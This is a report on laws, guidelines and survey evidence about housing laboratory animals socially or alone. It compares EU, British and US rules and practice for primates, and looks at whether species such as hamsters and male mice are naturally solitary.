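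In 1997 the countries in the treaty resolved that group housing, or at least pair housing, was preferable for all gregarious species if the animals got on. The resolution also recommended that laboratories avoid caging a primate alone without a specific scientific justification (Council of Europe, 1997). This was firmer than the 1986 guidelines, under which laboratories didn't need to give a reason, but it was still only guidance.

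The same countries began revising Appendix A in 1998 and adopted the new version unanimously in June 2006, according to the Council of Europe's *Appendix A to the ETS No.123* (2006). A year later the European Commission reissued the text as a recommendation to EU member states, *Guidelines for the accommodation and care of animals* (2007). It said that all animals except naturally solitary ones "should be socially housed in stable groups of compatible individuals", which is almost the same wording as the current law.

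The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2010) changed "should" to "shall". Member states had to apply it from January 2013, and its minimum enclosure sizes from January 2017. According to the Animal Welfare Institute, the directive made social housing the default for social species, a stricter position than the earlier advice on rats and mice.

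Some of the detail became weaker when the rule became binding, perhaps because governments were willing to recommend more than they would enforce. The 2007 guidelines recommended that an animal living alone keep visual, auditory, olfactory *and* tactile contact with others where possible. The Directive replaces that "and" with "and/or". The guidelines also recommended that a scientist who planned to house an animal alone consult the animal technician, and that the laboratory spend extra resources on that animal's care. The Directive's housing clause includes neither recommendation, although every laboratory must now have an animal-welfare body that advises staff on housing.

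### The social housing clause

The duty is in paragraph 3.3(a) of section A of Annex III, *Requirements for establishments and for the care and accommodation of animals*. It covers all the animals that the Directive protects (live vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses) except those that are naturally solitary. The annex doesn't define "naturally solitary" or list the solitary species, so laboratories and authorities have to work out which animals are exempt from each animal's biology.

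All other animals must live in "stable groups of compatible individuals". A group can be as small as two, since the smallest legal macaque enclosure holds only two adults. "Stable" means a laboratory should not keep replacing an animal's companions. Staff must carefully monitor any animal that joins or rejoins a group.

Rats grow, and near the end of a long study a group may no longer have the floor area per animal that the annex requires. The laboratory must then give priority to keeping the group together, even if this means some crowding.

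The general clause on social housing covers mice and rats, which have no specific clause. It is hardest to apply to male mice. The 2007 guidelines warned that male mice, adult hamsters and gerbils can attack each other severely, and accepted individual housing where harm was likely. Under the Directive, a laboratory that separates fighting male mice needs an exemption on welfare or health grounds, unless it can argue that they are naturally solitary.

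The annex requires staff to check every paired or grouped cat for social stress at least once a week. It sets no such schedule for macaques, whose fights can be fatal. Staff must check every animal daily for illness and injury, but a macaque whose cage-mate keeps it away from food may show no sign of either for some time.

### Who decides on an exemption

Article 33(3) of the Directive allows exemptions, for scientific, welfare or health reasons, from the housing standards in Annex III and from the general duty to provide suitable accommodation. A laboratory with an exemption must still keep any restriction on the animal's physiological and behavioural needs to a minimum, which is a separate duty under the same article.

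A researcher who needs to measure exactly what one macaque eats has a good reason to separate it from its companion at mealtimes, but not to keep it alone for the rest of the day. The duty to minimise restrictions gives an official a legal basis for refusing the longer separation.

In the United States, the animal care committee at the scientist's own institution grants scientific exemptions. In Europe, a "competent authority" designated by the member state must approve every project before it starts. The application must describe the housing. The authority must impartially assess any justification for departing from the standards and weigh the expected harm to the animals against the expected benefits. Member states may offer a simplified procedure for some routine projects, but not for those that use primates.

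The Directive is less specific about animals that live alone for reasons unrelated to an experiment. If two macaques in a breeding colony are separated because they fight, there is no project application for an authority to review. Each laboratory must have a designated veterinarian who advises on the animals' well-being, but national law determines who approves the separation.

The European system is also weaker on review. A project authorisation can last five years, and the Directive sets no interval for reconsidering single housing during that time. It requires only that single housing last for the "minimum period necessary". An American committee must look at a scientific exemption at least once a year. Three other European rules partly make up for this:

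- inspectors must visit every establishment that keeps primates at least once a year;
- a laboratory needs fresh approval for any change to a project that may harm the animals' welfare;
- the authority must assess every primate project again after it ends, including the harm it did.

The authority must also rate each procedure as mild, moderate or severe, or as "non-recovery" if the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic. The Directive lists a short period without social partners as mild, and "complete isolation for prolonged periods" of social species such as dogs and primates as severe. Harlow's chambers would count as severe. States must in principle forbid procedures that cause severe suffering that is likely to last and cannot be relieved.

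None of the examples covers the usual case, a macaque that lives alone for months but can see and hear its neighbours. Restrictions on housing count towards the rating, so the authority has to judge how severe this one is. The pairing experiments suggest that living this way is worse than a brief separation and much less harmful than total isolation, but they do not show where "moderate" should begin.

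### Infant primates and enclosure sizes

Annex III sets a minimum age for separating a young primate from its mother, and a minimum enclosure size. The table gives both for the main laboratory species. The volumes for marmosets, tamarins and squirrel monkeys are the minimum floor area multiplied by the minimum height.

| Species | Earliest separation from mother | Smallest enclosure for one or two adults |
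|---|---|---|
| Marmosets | 8 months | 0.75 cubic metres |
| Tamarins | 8 months | 2.25 cubic metres |
| Squirrel monkeys | 6 months | 3.6 cubic metres |
| Macaques and vervets | 8 months | 3.6 cubic metres |
| Baboons | 8 months | 12.6 cubic metres |

The 2007 guidelines set the same minimum age of eight months for separating macaques from their mothers, but preferred twelve. They warned that separation before six months can cause distress and lasting abnormalities, which fits the findings of Harlow and his successors. The American regulation sets no minimum age.

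A minimum age for separation from the mother rules out nursery rearing from birth, the strongest known risk factor for self-injury. Laboratories can get exemptions, for instance when a mother has rejected her infant. Eight months is still early, since even the self-injuring monkeys in Novak and Meyer's review had on average stayed in their groups longer. A macaque in a European laboratory that leaves its mother at that age therefore depends on the social housing clause for company afterwards.

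An adult macaque housed alone in Europe gets at least 3.6 cubic metres, about twelve times the 0.30 cubic metres that the American *Guide* recommends. The treaty's 1986 guidelines suggested about 0.8 cubic metres for one or two monkeys of 7 to 9 kilograms.

Housing macaques singly is expensive in Europe because the minimum enclosure is 3.6 cubic metres for either one adult or two, so a laboratory that separates a pair needs a second enclosure of that size. The American minimum is a fixed floor area per animal, so it creates no such cost. The European minimum thus gives laboratories a financial reason to pair their macaques, much as the American exercise rule does for dogs.

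The figure of 3.6 did not come from an experiment that found a threshold. The experts who advised the Council of Europe on primates concluded that single housing, small cages and bare surroundings cause abnormal behaviour in combination, so research could not produce a minimum size on its own. The American figure has no better basis. *Space requirement stipulations for caged non-human primates in the United States* (Reinhardt, Liss and Stevens, 1996) points out that the studies used to defend that figure tested only cages without raised structures, and argues that monkeys could be expected to do little with extra empty space.

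Space probably matters more once a monkey has a companion. The same experts cited a study in which pairs of marmosets were more aggressive in smaller cages. The 2007 guidelines recommended screens that let grouped primates get out of each other's sight, and several escape routes so that a dominant animal cannot trap another. The 0.6 cubic metres that the *Guide* recommends for a pair of macaques leaves little room for screens or escape routes. A country that copied Europe's rule on companions but kept American cage sizes might see more pairs fail.

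### Changes to the annexes up to December 2026

To keep up with science, the European Commission can update Annex III without a new directive from the Parliament and the Council, but it has seldom done so. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), published in June, lists a single update since November 2018, the 2024 measure on octopuses and their relatives that applies from December 2026.

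The update also covers zebrafish and several songbirds. Laboratories must avoid "prolonged single housing" of zebrafish. A great tit or blue tit kept alone needs 3 square metres, compared with 1 square metre for each bird in a single-sex group of up to ten. Laboratories may keep larger groups only if staff regularly check for aggression.

The European Commission explained that it had lacked good evidence about these species in 2010. It did not change the social housing clause or the primate rules. Eurogroup for Animals argued for a broader revision in *More comprehensive update of annexes of animals in science Directive needed*.

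Evidence about macaques has also grown since 2010, including the 2014 comparison in which part-time pairing did better than protected contact. The annex still treats hearing, smelling, seeing and touching another monkey as interchangeable. The Commission could use the same power to update the annex by ranking these forms of contact, or by requiring part-time pairing wherever an experiment permits it.

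### The American Guide

The National Research Council's 2011 *Guide* made social housing the default in many American laboratories too, and for all social species. The *Guide* is not a law, but the Public Health Service, the group of federal health agencies that includes NIH, funds research on live vertebrates only at institutions that promise in writing to base their animal care on it. NIH's Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare treats social housing as the default at these institutions and accepts exceptions for incompatible animals, veterinary concerns, and scientific needs that the animal care committee has approved. An institution that ignores this default risks losing its grants. Laboratories that want accreditation from AAALAC must also meet the *Guide*.

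This matters most for mice and rats. Congress has excluded those bred for research from the Animal Welfare Act, so the *Guide* is the main source of any American duty to house them with others. A private company with no federal funding and no accreditation can house a mouse alone for life without breaking a federal rule on companionship. If the company keeps a macaque, it must comply with section 3.81 but not the *Guide*. In Europe the duty is the same whoever funds the research.

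### Farms and pets

Similar rules protect some animals outside laboratories. When agricultural research has to reproduce farm conditions, Annex III requires only that the animals get the protection that farm law gives commercial farm animals.

On European farms, a calf may not live in an individual pen after the age of eight weeks unless a veterinarian certifies that its health or behaviour requires it. Before then it may live alone, but the pen must have perforated walls so that it can see and touch other calves. A farmer may take a calf from its mother soon after birth and keep it in such a pen for those first weeks. This is almost the reverse of the rule for macaques, which must stay with their mothers for their first eight months.

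Since 2013, all but the smallest European pig farms have had to keep sows in groups from four weeks after mating until a week before they are due to give birth. This covers about eleven weeks of a pregnancy that lasts about sixteen. Farmers may temporarily separate pigs that are ill, injured, very aggressive or under attack from others.

Both farm rules are easier to enforce than the laboratory clause, because an inspector only has to check dates and count the animals in each pen. But unlike the laboratory rules, they allow exemptions that spare small farms a burden and are unrelated to the animals' needs. Farms with fewer than six calves need not group them, and farms with fewer than ten sows may keep them individually if each can turn round easily.

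Swiss law extends the idea to pets. The 2008 animal protection ordinance requires anyone who keeps an animal of a social species to give it suitable contact with its own kind. Owners must keep at least two guinea pigs together. When one of a pair dies, the owner generally has to find the survivor a new companion or a new home. If the new companion is younger, it is likely to outlive the survivor and need a companion in turn.

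Under the Swiss ordinance, a person can be a substitute companion for a cat, but not for a guinea pig. A cat that lives alone must have daily contact with people or be able to see other cats.

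## 2003 to 2026: how many laboratory primates live alone, and why

*Evaluating Behavioral Management Practices for Laboratory Nonhuman Primates*, a survey published in January 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on how laboratories house their primates. It found that 81 per cent of primates had social housing, but only about half of caged rhesus macaques did, whether in the United States, Britain or the European Union.

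### The 2026 survey

Kate Baker of the Tulane primate centre in Louisiana designed the survey with Mark Prescott of the NC3Rs, a British government-backed centre that works to replace, reduce and refine animal experiments. They wanted to compare the three regions and find practices worth copying. Between November 2019 and February 2020 they invited more than 80 people at primate facilities to take part, and advertised the survey online and through primatology societies. Forty-nine facilities answered anonymously: 29 in the United States, 7 in Britain and 13 in the EU group, including one in Switzerland.

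Facilities with good programmes may have been more willing to volunteer, and nobody knows how many declined. The American facilities reported 47,367 primates, less than half the national total, judging by NPR's *Scientists Push To House More Lab Monkeys In Pairs* (2017), which gives a government count of 109,821 for the previous year. The EU sample had 2,799 animals and the British sample had 676.

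| Share with social housing | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| All primates | 93% | 96% | 80% |
| Primates kept indoors | 89% | 96% | 65% |
| Primates kept in cages | 76% | 69% | 58% |

Many American primates live in outdoor breeding colonies, which have to be social, so excluding them lowers the share of American primates housed socially by 15 percentage points. No British facility kept primates outdoors. Europe's lead shrinks in the last row, which also excludes indoor group pens. Much of that lead comes from keeping more animals in pens rather than from housing more caged animals with companions.

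Europe's lead disappears for caged rhesus macaques. Between 47 and 49 per cent were housed socially in each region, although European law requires companions and the American regulation does not. The law may have little effect on these animals. Another possibility is that European laboratories move compatible macaques into pens, so that those left in cages are the hardest to house with others, or that caged rhesus macaques everywhere are used in the experiments that most often separate them. The survey data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

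Britain's 96 per cent is also high partly because few of the animals surveyed there were rhesus macaques. All the long-tailed macaques had social housing, but only 62 per cent of the rhesus macaques did, so rhesus macaques can have made up only about a tenth of the total. The survey gives some of the credit for British standards to guidelines that the NC3Rs drew up, so Prescott was partly assessing his own organisation's work.

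The survey counted monkeys in part-time pairs or protected contact as singly housed, which can change the result a great deal. *Recommendations for Abnormal Behaviour Ethograms in Monkey Research* describes 1,327 rhesus macaques kept indoors at the California primate centre. Some changed housing during the study, so the records contain 1,510 entries: 685 for monkeys alone, 314 for monkeys in full-time pairs, 405 for those in pairs that staff separated at night and 106 for those with a neighbour behind a grate. Full-time pairs make up 21 per cent of the entries, and full-time and daytime pairs together make up 48 per cent. Part-time pairing did about as well as full-time pairing in the 2014 experiment, so the survey probably overstates how many monkeys go without the benefits of company.

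Some of the monkeys living alone are infants. Ten American facilities in the survey reported on nurseries for infants taken from their mothers. Five of them separated some infants at birth, and all ten sometimes housed infants singly. The most common reasons were severe illness and abusive or incompetent mothers, but five facilities had a policy of delaying companionship, for example while infants were in incubators or to discourage clinging. Two housed infants alone because no companion was available. The number of facilities is small, but the practice matters because nursery rearing is linked to self-injury.

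### The American figure since 2003

Baker had already helped run two surveys of American facilities. *Survey of environmental enhancement programs for laboratory primates* (Baker, Weed and Crockett, 2007) reported the 2003 results and concluded that social housing of caged primates had expanded less than many behavioural scientists would have hoped. *Survey of 2014 behavioral management programs for laboratory primates* (Baker, 2016) found a large improvement. The 2026 survey found almost no further improvement.

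| Indoor primates with social housing, US | 2003 | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All species | 46% | 64% | 65% |
| Rhesus macaques | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Long-tailed macaques | 38% | 77% | 77% |
| Pig-tailed macaques | 15% | 42% | 69% |
| Baboons | 7% | 21% | 61% |

Rhesus and long-tailed macaques made up 84 per cent of the indoor animals. The share of rhesus macaques living with companions hardly changed in 17 years, so the doubling among long-tailed macaques probably explains most of the early rise. The share kept rising among pig-tailed macaques and baboons after 2014, but there were too few of them to affect the total much.

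The trend is less certain than the table suggests. Twenty-two facilities answered in 2003 and 29 in 2020, and because the last survey was anonymous, nobody can track individual facilities over time. The published figures also conflict. Baker's 2016 article puts single housing in 2003 at 59 per cent, which would make the social share 41 per cent, not 46. With either figure, the social share rose greatly by 2014.

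### Why other counts disagree

*Association of Primate Veterinarians 2014 Nonhuman Primate Housing Survey* (Bennett, 2016), a survey by American primate veterinarians, reported that 84 per cent of primates lived in pairs or groups in 2014, 20 percentage points more than in a USDA survey of 2000 and 2001. The association's board openly supported the work in order to refute a New England Anti-Vivisection Society petition, which claimed that single housing had not declined since the 1991 regulation.

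Bennett's survey covered about 90 per cent of the primates in American research facilities, a much larger share than the 2026 survey. It was also comparable with the government's earlier survey. According to PRIM&R, an association for people who oversee research ethics, Bennett's questions followed USDA's and covered five housing arrangements for each of the department's six groups of primates.

Bennett's 84 per cent includes breeding colonies. Baker's survey for the same year covered 31,720 primates in group enclosures and 27,916 in indoor cages, and 65 per cent of the caged primates had companions. Together, these give a social share of about 83 or 84 per cent, which agrees with Bennett's figure. The 65 per cent is more useful for judging what happens to a monkey in an experiment. Bennett's figures do answer the petition's claim about the overall proportion, but that proportion would rise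 if breeding colonies grew, even if no caged monkey gained a companion.

*Single Housing of Primates in US Laboratories* (Chandna, Niebo and colleagues, 2015) used the annual reports that laboratories sent to USDA and described single housing as a growing problem. Three of its four authors worked for PETA, which campaigns against animal experiments, and they wanted the government to do more about single housing and publish more about it. According to PETA's *Group calls for more transparency of experiments on primates* (2015), the number of facilities that reported housing primates alone for experimental reasons rose from 30 (16 per cent) in 2010 to 53 (29 per cent) in 2013.

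This is a count of facilities, so a laboratory with one solitary macaque counts as much as one with a thousand, and the count can rise while the number of solitary monkeys falls. The increase may also reflect fuller reporting. In Baker's 2014 survey, 72 per cent of facilities said scientific exemptions limited their social housing. Her sample consisted mainly of large facilities, which are more likely to have at least one exempt animal, but the gap between her figure and the reported one is wide enough to suggest that many laboratories had not reported their exemptions.

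### Missing partners, staff and space

Laboratories most often say they house primates alone because they lack suitable partners. In the 2026 survey, 98 per cent of the facilities that answered gave this reason, including every American and British one. Yet none of the three regions allows an exemption for this reason alone.

BMC's *Factors Leading to Use of Single Housing*, by behavioural specialists at the American primate centres, distinguishes 14 practical reasons for housing a monkey alone from the legal grounds for exemption. A study may have an odd number of animals, or the only possible partner may be of the opposite sex when the laboratory allows neither breeding nor birth control. Other monkeys live alone while staff wait for a suitable cage, a test result, or an answer from the scientist in charge. The specialists recommend recording these reasons as carefully as the legal ones,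 so that a facility can see, for example, how many monkeys live alone because it has not bought enough linked cages.

Laboratories could avoid many of these shortages by planning ahead. British facilities typically receive monkeys in pairs or groups that the supplier has already formed. A vasectomy lets a male live with females. Scientists can also infect animals at the same time, so that more of them have the same infection status and can share a cage.

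Staff also rule out possible partners by ending introductions too early. About two thirds of facilities waited to see friendly behaviour before calling an introduction successful. In rhesus macaques, however, grooming is rare during introductions and predicts the outcome poorly. Sitting close together without conflict and threatening other monkeys together are better signs. A laboratory that insists on grooming may separate two macaques that could have lived together, and then record both as lacking a partner.

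Of the American facilities, 41 per cent also reported a shortage of space and 33 per cent a shortage of time or staff. No British facility reported either. The American facilities were much larger, with a median of 1,377 primates compared with 28 in the British ones. Only 5 per cent of American facilities named cost itself as an obstacle, and none thought that companions had no benefit.

Federal inspectors found about 50 monkeys at Augusta University in Georgia, almost all caged alone, and a university official said they were too aggressive to pair. The university then hired someone with long experience of primates, who gradually introduced the monkeys to each other. By 2017, 60 per cent had social housing, the university's director of veterinary services told NPR. This is the university's own account of a single colony, but it is good evidence against accepting aggression as a reason to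 house monkeys alone before someone competent has tried to introduce them.

The share of American facilities reporting behavioural exemptions from social housing rose from 49 per cent in 2014 to 73 per cent in 2020, while the share reporting clinical exemptions fell from 51 to 37 per cent.

### Testing the scientific grounds

Scientific exemptions applied at 83 per cent of American facilities, 60 per cent of those in the EU group and 33 per cent of British ones. The table shows how many facilities gave each reason, out of those that answered and did that kind of work. The counts were calculated from the percentages in the 2026 survey.

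| Ground for single housing | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of cross-infection | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 12 of 16 |
| Urine collection | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 13 |
| Tethering | 1 of 3 | Not reported | 8 of 13 |
| Measuring food or fluid intake | 1 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 11 of 17 |
| Expected rapid decline in health | 2 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 9 of 17 |
| Restricted diets | 1 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 18 |
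| Implants in the skull | 0 of 7 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 13 |

Britain's record looks excellent, but for several of the grounds for single housing it depends on one or two facilities. Their experience shows that companionship is possible in such work, but not necessarily in every study.

#### Infection

Scientists worry that cage-mates will pass a virus back and forth and spoil the results. For this reason, researchers at Johns Hopkins University housed SIV-infected macaques separately for two decades, until the veterinarian Bob Adams persuaded them to try pairs. Kelly Metcalf Pate, who studies HIV with these monkeys, told NPR that pairing improved the research, partly because most patients do not live in isolation. Collins reported higher virus levels in solitary pigtail macaques, which suggests that single housing can itself distort an infection study.

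In *Opportunities for Refinement of Non-Human Primate Vaccine Studies* (2021), Prescott, Clark and colleagues collected experience from laboratories that study dangerous diseases. British and French teams kept primates in pairs or groups after infecting them. Canada's national microbiology laboratory had housed macaques in pairs for more than seven years at the highest level of biological containment. The teams had not seen healthy animals attack sick companions. They found illness easier to spot in socially housed monkeys, because a sick monkey behaves differently from its cage-mates. The US Food and Drug Administration has accepted British vaccine studies that used socially housed primates.

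These laboratories avoid most of the problem by giving every animal in a cage the same treatment and the same dose of the infectious agent. But cagemates can infect each other, so six monkeys housed together don't count as six independent tests of a vaccine, and a study may need more cages to reach a firm result.

Separation is easier to justify in some experiments. In a study of whether a dormant infection returns after treatment, a companion could re-expose the animal, making it unclear whether the original infection had returned. Even then, the monkeys could live together until they are infected, but many American laboratories separate them earlier, before moving them into the infection rooms.

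The evidence from these laboratories is mainly practical experience. Prescott and colleagues thought calmer animals could produce less variable data, but knew of no experiment designed to prove it.

#### Urine, food and fluids

Urine collection is the only scientific ground that British facilities reported for housing primates alone. A study that needs all of one monkey's urine justifies separating the monkey from its companion while staff collect it. Staff can train monkeys to urinate on request, or keep companions behind mesh during a short separation. In studies of how the body absorbs and excretes a drug, urine pooled from several animals is sometimes enough. One group-housing system gave the same average excretion and variation as traditional single cages.

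Measuring food intake raises a similar problem. Laboratories can separate monkeys for meals or use expensive feeders that read a microchip and open only for the right animal. Macaques that work for food or water in brain experiments can live with companions if staff manage their intake carefully. If testing keeps monkeys apart during the day, they can still spend the night together, when they often huddle. In vaccine studies, individual intake is seldom the main result, so staff can usually measure what a pair eats and weigh each animal.

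#### Tethers and implants

A tether connects a monkey to equipment outside its cage, usually to deliver a drug or draw blood. A cage-mate could get tangled in it or damage it. For occasional blood samples, a port under the skin can replace the tether, but continuous dosing and very frequent sampling are harder to do through a port. Some laboratories have paired a tethered monkey with an untethered one it already knew, and others use cages that allow contact through a barrier, so tethering is a stronger reason to limit contact than to end it.

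Implants are now a weak reason for housing a monkey alone. Researchers used to assume that a companion would pull out any device, but Mollie Bloomsmith, who led behavioural management at the Yerkes primate centre, told NPR that pairing monkeys with many kinds of implant had become widespread and successful. Surveys support her account. Among American facilities that used skull implants, the share giving them as a reason for single housing fell from 31 to 8 per cent between 2014 and 2020. The equivalent share fell from 45 per cent to zero for eye coils, which track where a monkey is looking, and from 57 per cent to zero for jackets. Only 10 to 13 facilities answered each of these questions in 2020, but all three shares fell.

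Despite this progress, the share of American facilities with any scientific exemption rose from 72 to 83 per cent. The devices may have affected too few monkeys to change the total much. The share of facilities also doesn't measure how many animals each exemption covers, so it is unclear from the surveys whether more monkeys are kept alone for scientific reasons than in 2014.

#### How British facilities managed

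British laboratories combined several of these methods. They bought monkeys that already knew each other, kept them in larger pens and gave cage-mates the same treatment. Public Health England built a containment system of connected cages behind clear screens, with air flowing away from the staff, so that infected macaques could live in groups. British research funders have also made high housing standards a condition of grants, and reviewers check applications against those standards.

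British laboratories still house some primates alone. All the facilities that answered reported behavioural or welfare exemptions, and more than a third of the rhesus macaques still lacked full social housing. But British laboratories mostly do not assume that an entire type of experiment requires single housing.

### How a committee should test a request

Eric Hutchinson, a veterinarian at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it is easy to find a "reasonable-sounding justification" for keeping animals apart until somebody else does the same experiment with animals housed in pairs. An animal care committee therefore needs to know which experiments other laboratories have done with pair-housed animals. OLAW, NIH's animal welfare office, advises committees to rely on current science instead of historical precedent, and to use pilot studies.

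NIH's *Guidelines for Social Housing of Social Species* (2025) tell scientists in its own laboratories what a request to house a primate alone should cover:

- which part of the experiment requires it, and whether the animal can live with others afterwards;
- a plan and timetable for returning the animal to company;
- how behavioural staff or the veterinarian will improve its conditions and speed its return;
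- any intervals during the study when it could have a companion.

Under these guidelines, a scientist who asks to keep a macaque alone for a year to collect its urine would have to identify the collection days and explain why the macaque can't have a companion on the other days. A committee should also ask whether contact through mesh would spoil the samples. If the only justification is that the laboratory has always done it this way, the committee has no scientific reason to approve the full year.

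The American Society of Primatologists takes a similar view in *Social Housing for Nonhuman Primates Housed in Captive Settings* (2014, revised September 2026). It says committees should limit an exemption to the phase of the study that needs it, and should consider including a member with doctoral-level training in primate behaviour. It does not accept expected cost, a shortage of cages or fear of a citation as sufficient reasons for an exemption. The society now recommends permanent, unrestricted social housing, with part-time or limited contact as second best. In 1999 it doubted that the evidence supported such a ranking.

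Committees also need to notice when an approved reason for housing an animal alone has ended. Silverman (2020) describes a scenario in which two male macaques that had lived together for over a year were separated for a drug study. After nearly eight weeks, the scientists found a contaminant in the injections and stopped. They expected to restart in two weeks, so the committee left the monkeys apart. The delay grew to more than six weeks, and the monkeys were still alone when the company cancelled the study.

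Betty Goldentyer, replying for USDA, said the regulations set no limit on how long an animal may live alone. She recommended a specific plan for reuniting the pair, with a time frame that staff could monitor. Patricia Brown of NIH said poor communication had left them alone unnecessarily, and she wanted more frequent reviews. Rhett Stout, a veterinarian at Louisiana State University, suggested starting 30-day veterinary reviews as soon as a study ends or falls through. His proposal would close a gap in the yearly review at little cost.

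Outsiders have few ways to check how well committees do this. Laboratories used to describe scientific exemptions in their annual reports to USDA. PETA's researchers judged that 36 per cent of the laboratories reporting single housing in 2010 explained it inadequately, and 47 per cent in 2013. PETA says that after its researchers asked about the missing information, USDA told laboratories to stop reporting it. Scientists could partly make up for this by describing the animals' housing, and the reasons for any separation, in their published papers, as Prescott and colleagues recommend.

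### The Arizona State University complaint

A recent case shows how little an inspection may reveal about why a primate is housed alone. *The Loneliest Monkeys in America* (2026), by the advocacy group Rise for Animals, describes the case using official records, including an anonymous complaint to federal regulators.

According to the complaint, 16 long-tailed macaques arrived at Arizona State University in March 2025, and the laboratory refused to pair any of them because males might fight and endanger the study. The complainant pointed out that eight were female. The complainant also alleged that several of the monkeys bit themselves or behaved abnormally in other ways, and that management nevertheless ignored staff and would not try even partial contact. A federal inspector looked at the monkeys and the records in May and issued no citation.

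If the complaint is accurate, the laboratory's reason for housing the animals alone was poor. A risk of fighting between males does not explain why eight females lived alone. The laboratory could also have tested compatibility through mesh before allowing full contact. Long-tailed macaques are among the easier species to house socially, since 77 per cent of those kept indoors in American laboratories had companions in 2020.

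But the study may have had reasons for separating the females that the complaint does not mention, and Rise for Animals does not quote the committee's justification or the university's reply. The group concludes that the laboratory fully complied and that the rules were working as intended, but the lack of a citation shows only that the inspector recorded no violation. She had apparently seen both the animals and the paperwork, so a more complete inspection might not have changed the result. If the committee had approved an exemption, USDA's position that it cannot interfere with approved research would have left her little room to question whether the reason was good enough.

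## Species that live alone by nature

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) exempts "naturally solitary" animals from its social housing requirement. A laboratory that wants to keep a macaque alone has to justify an exemption, but one that keeps a Syrian hamster alone may not have to. The directive's limits on how long single housing may last and its requirement of sensory contact don't cover solitary species either. These protections therefore depend heavily on how laboratories decide which species are solitary.

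### Four possible tests

The most obvious evidence of whether a species is solitary by nature is how its adults live in the wild, though they may live alone there because food is scarce or scattered, which is not the case in a cage. Researchers can also let captive animals choose between company and solitude, compare signs of stress in animals housed alone and together, or house them together and count the injuries. The results of these tests often conflict.

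| | Syrian hamster | Male house mouse | *Octopus laqueus* |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Alone except to mate | One male with several females and young | Separate dens, often close together |
| Given a choice | Prefers company | Prefers familiar males | Shares dens less than chance predicts |
| Signs of stress | Little difference | Studies conflict | No data |
| Housed together | From no wounds to 40% wounded | From no wounds to 55% wounded | Few losses |

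Each test also has its own weakness. A choice test shows what an animal approaches, which may not be good for it. Stress hormones rise during exercise and mating, so a high reading does not always mean distress. Injuries are easy to count, but their number depends heavily on how staff formed the group.

### Syrian hamsters

In the wild, Syrian hamsters meet only to mate, according to NC3Rs' *Housing and husbandry*. Captive ones nevertheless seem to like company. Arnold and Estep (1990), in *Effects of housing on social preference and behaviour in male golden hamsters*, put an unfamiliar male into a five-chamber cage with four littermates for about 46 hours. The hamsters generally preferred to be with others, and males housed in groups of five grew better than males housed alone. However, 40 per cent of the animals had wounds. Arnold and Gillaspy (1994), in *Assessing laboratory life for Golden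 Hamsters*, found that females also preferred company, but that group housing again led to wounds, as well as more obesity. They suggested housing hamsters in pairs as a compromise.

A later paper, *Social housing and social isolation* (2017), compared hamsters that lived alone for four weeks with hamsters in stable groups of five. None of the grouped animals had wounds, and cortisol levels in blood and faeces were the same in both conditions. The grouped hamsters had more fat and a slightly smaller thymus, an immune organ that shrinks under prolonged stress. The researchers concluded that Syrian hamsters tolerate either arrangement.

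Familiarity probably explains much of the difference in wounds, since Arnold and Estep had introduced a stranger without preparation. The NC3Rs recommends forming groups from juveniles, such as littermates, and warns that fighting becomes more likely as the animals age. Females are usually more aggressive than males, and both sexes fight more when days are short, as in winter. Cleaning the cage can also start a fight, because it removes familiar smells. Unlike some species, hamsters do not settle a conflict and move on, and their fights can quickly become fatal.

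The 2017 paper also gives a reason to distrust choice tests. In earlier work, the same laboratory found that hamsters came to prefer a place where they had fought another hamster, whether they had won or lost. A hamster that approaches another may therefore be looking for a fight.

The Directive does not classify hamsters as social or solitary. It requires a cage of at least 800 square centimetres and 250 square centimetres for each animal over 100 grams, so the smallest legal cage can hold three adults. These rules allow group housing without clearly requiring it, which is roughly what the evidence supports. Requiring a companion for every adult hamster would get some of them killed, but these studies give no reason to separate littermates that get on.

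Laboratories can still be too quick to label a species solitary. In *Perineuronal Nets in Syrian Hamsters*, hamsters lived in groups of three to five from weaning, then were moved to single cages at least eight days before behavioural tests. The paper cites the 2017 experiment as evidence that single housing harms neither behaviour nor general health. But that experiment mainly measured hormones, organs and weight, and its results were about as favourable to group housing as to single housing.

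### Male mice

House mice live in groups. A wild group usually consists of one territorial male, several females and their young, and the male often attacks rivals. Laboratories separate the sexes to avoid breeding unwanted mice, so a male lives either with other males or alone. Kappel, Hawkins and Mendl (2017), in *To Group or Not to Group?*, point out that both arrangements can cause serious welfare problems.

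The best recent evidence comes from a trial with about 250 mice at four laboratories. Mallien, Munk and colleagues (2026), in *Laboratory conditions matter*, took littermates from one breeder at five weeks of age and housed them alone or in single-sex groups of four. At every site, grouped males attacked each other more than grouped females did. Only one laboratory found wounds, in 55 per cent of its grouped males. Most of the wounds were minor, but one male's injuries were so severe that staff killed it and broke up its group.

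At that same laboratory, males living alone had more stress hormone in their faeces than grouped males, by about one standard deviation. Wounds and hormone levels therefore supported opposite decisions about whether to separate these mice. However, the hormone result may make group housing look better than it was, because the researchers excluded the cage with the worst fighting. Across all four sites, housing had no consistent effect on stress hormones, which varied more with the laboratory.

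Females housed in groups of four built more complex nests than females living alone, but this may be because more mice were building. Males showed no such difference.

Other studies also conflict. Despite its title, the 2025 paper *Male mice prefer to live on their own* used a behavioural test of mood, not preference. The researchers first checked that the test could detect the effect of long-term treatment with a stress hormone, which they used to imitate depression. Group-housed males then scored about as badly as the treated mice. In earlier work that Mallien and colleagues cite, males given a choice preferred to be with males they knew.

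Isolation can harm males too. In *Prolonged social isolation promotes depressive-like behavior in male and female mice*, solitary males lost weight in the first weeks and then gained less than males with company, even though solitary mice ate more. Solitary females did not lose weight. Some of the males' loss may come from the extra energy needed to keep warm without a cage-mate, but that would not explain why only males lost weight. On this measure, isolation affected males more than females, contrary to the usual advice that females need company more.

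Pairs may suit males better than larger groups. Melotti, Kästner and Eick (2019), in *Can live with ‘em, can live without ‘em*, followed 32 males housed in pairs from weaning. They showed little aggression and became friendlier with age, but could adapt to living alone if separated.

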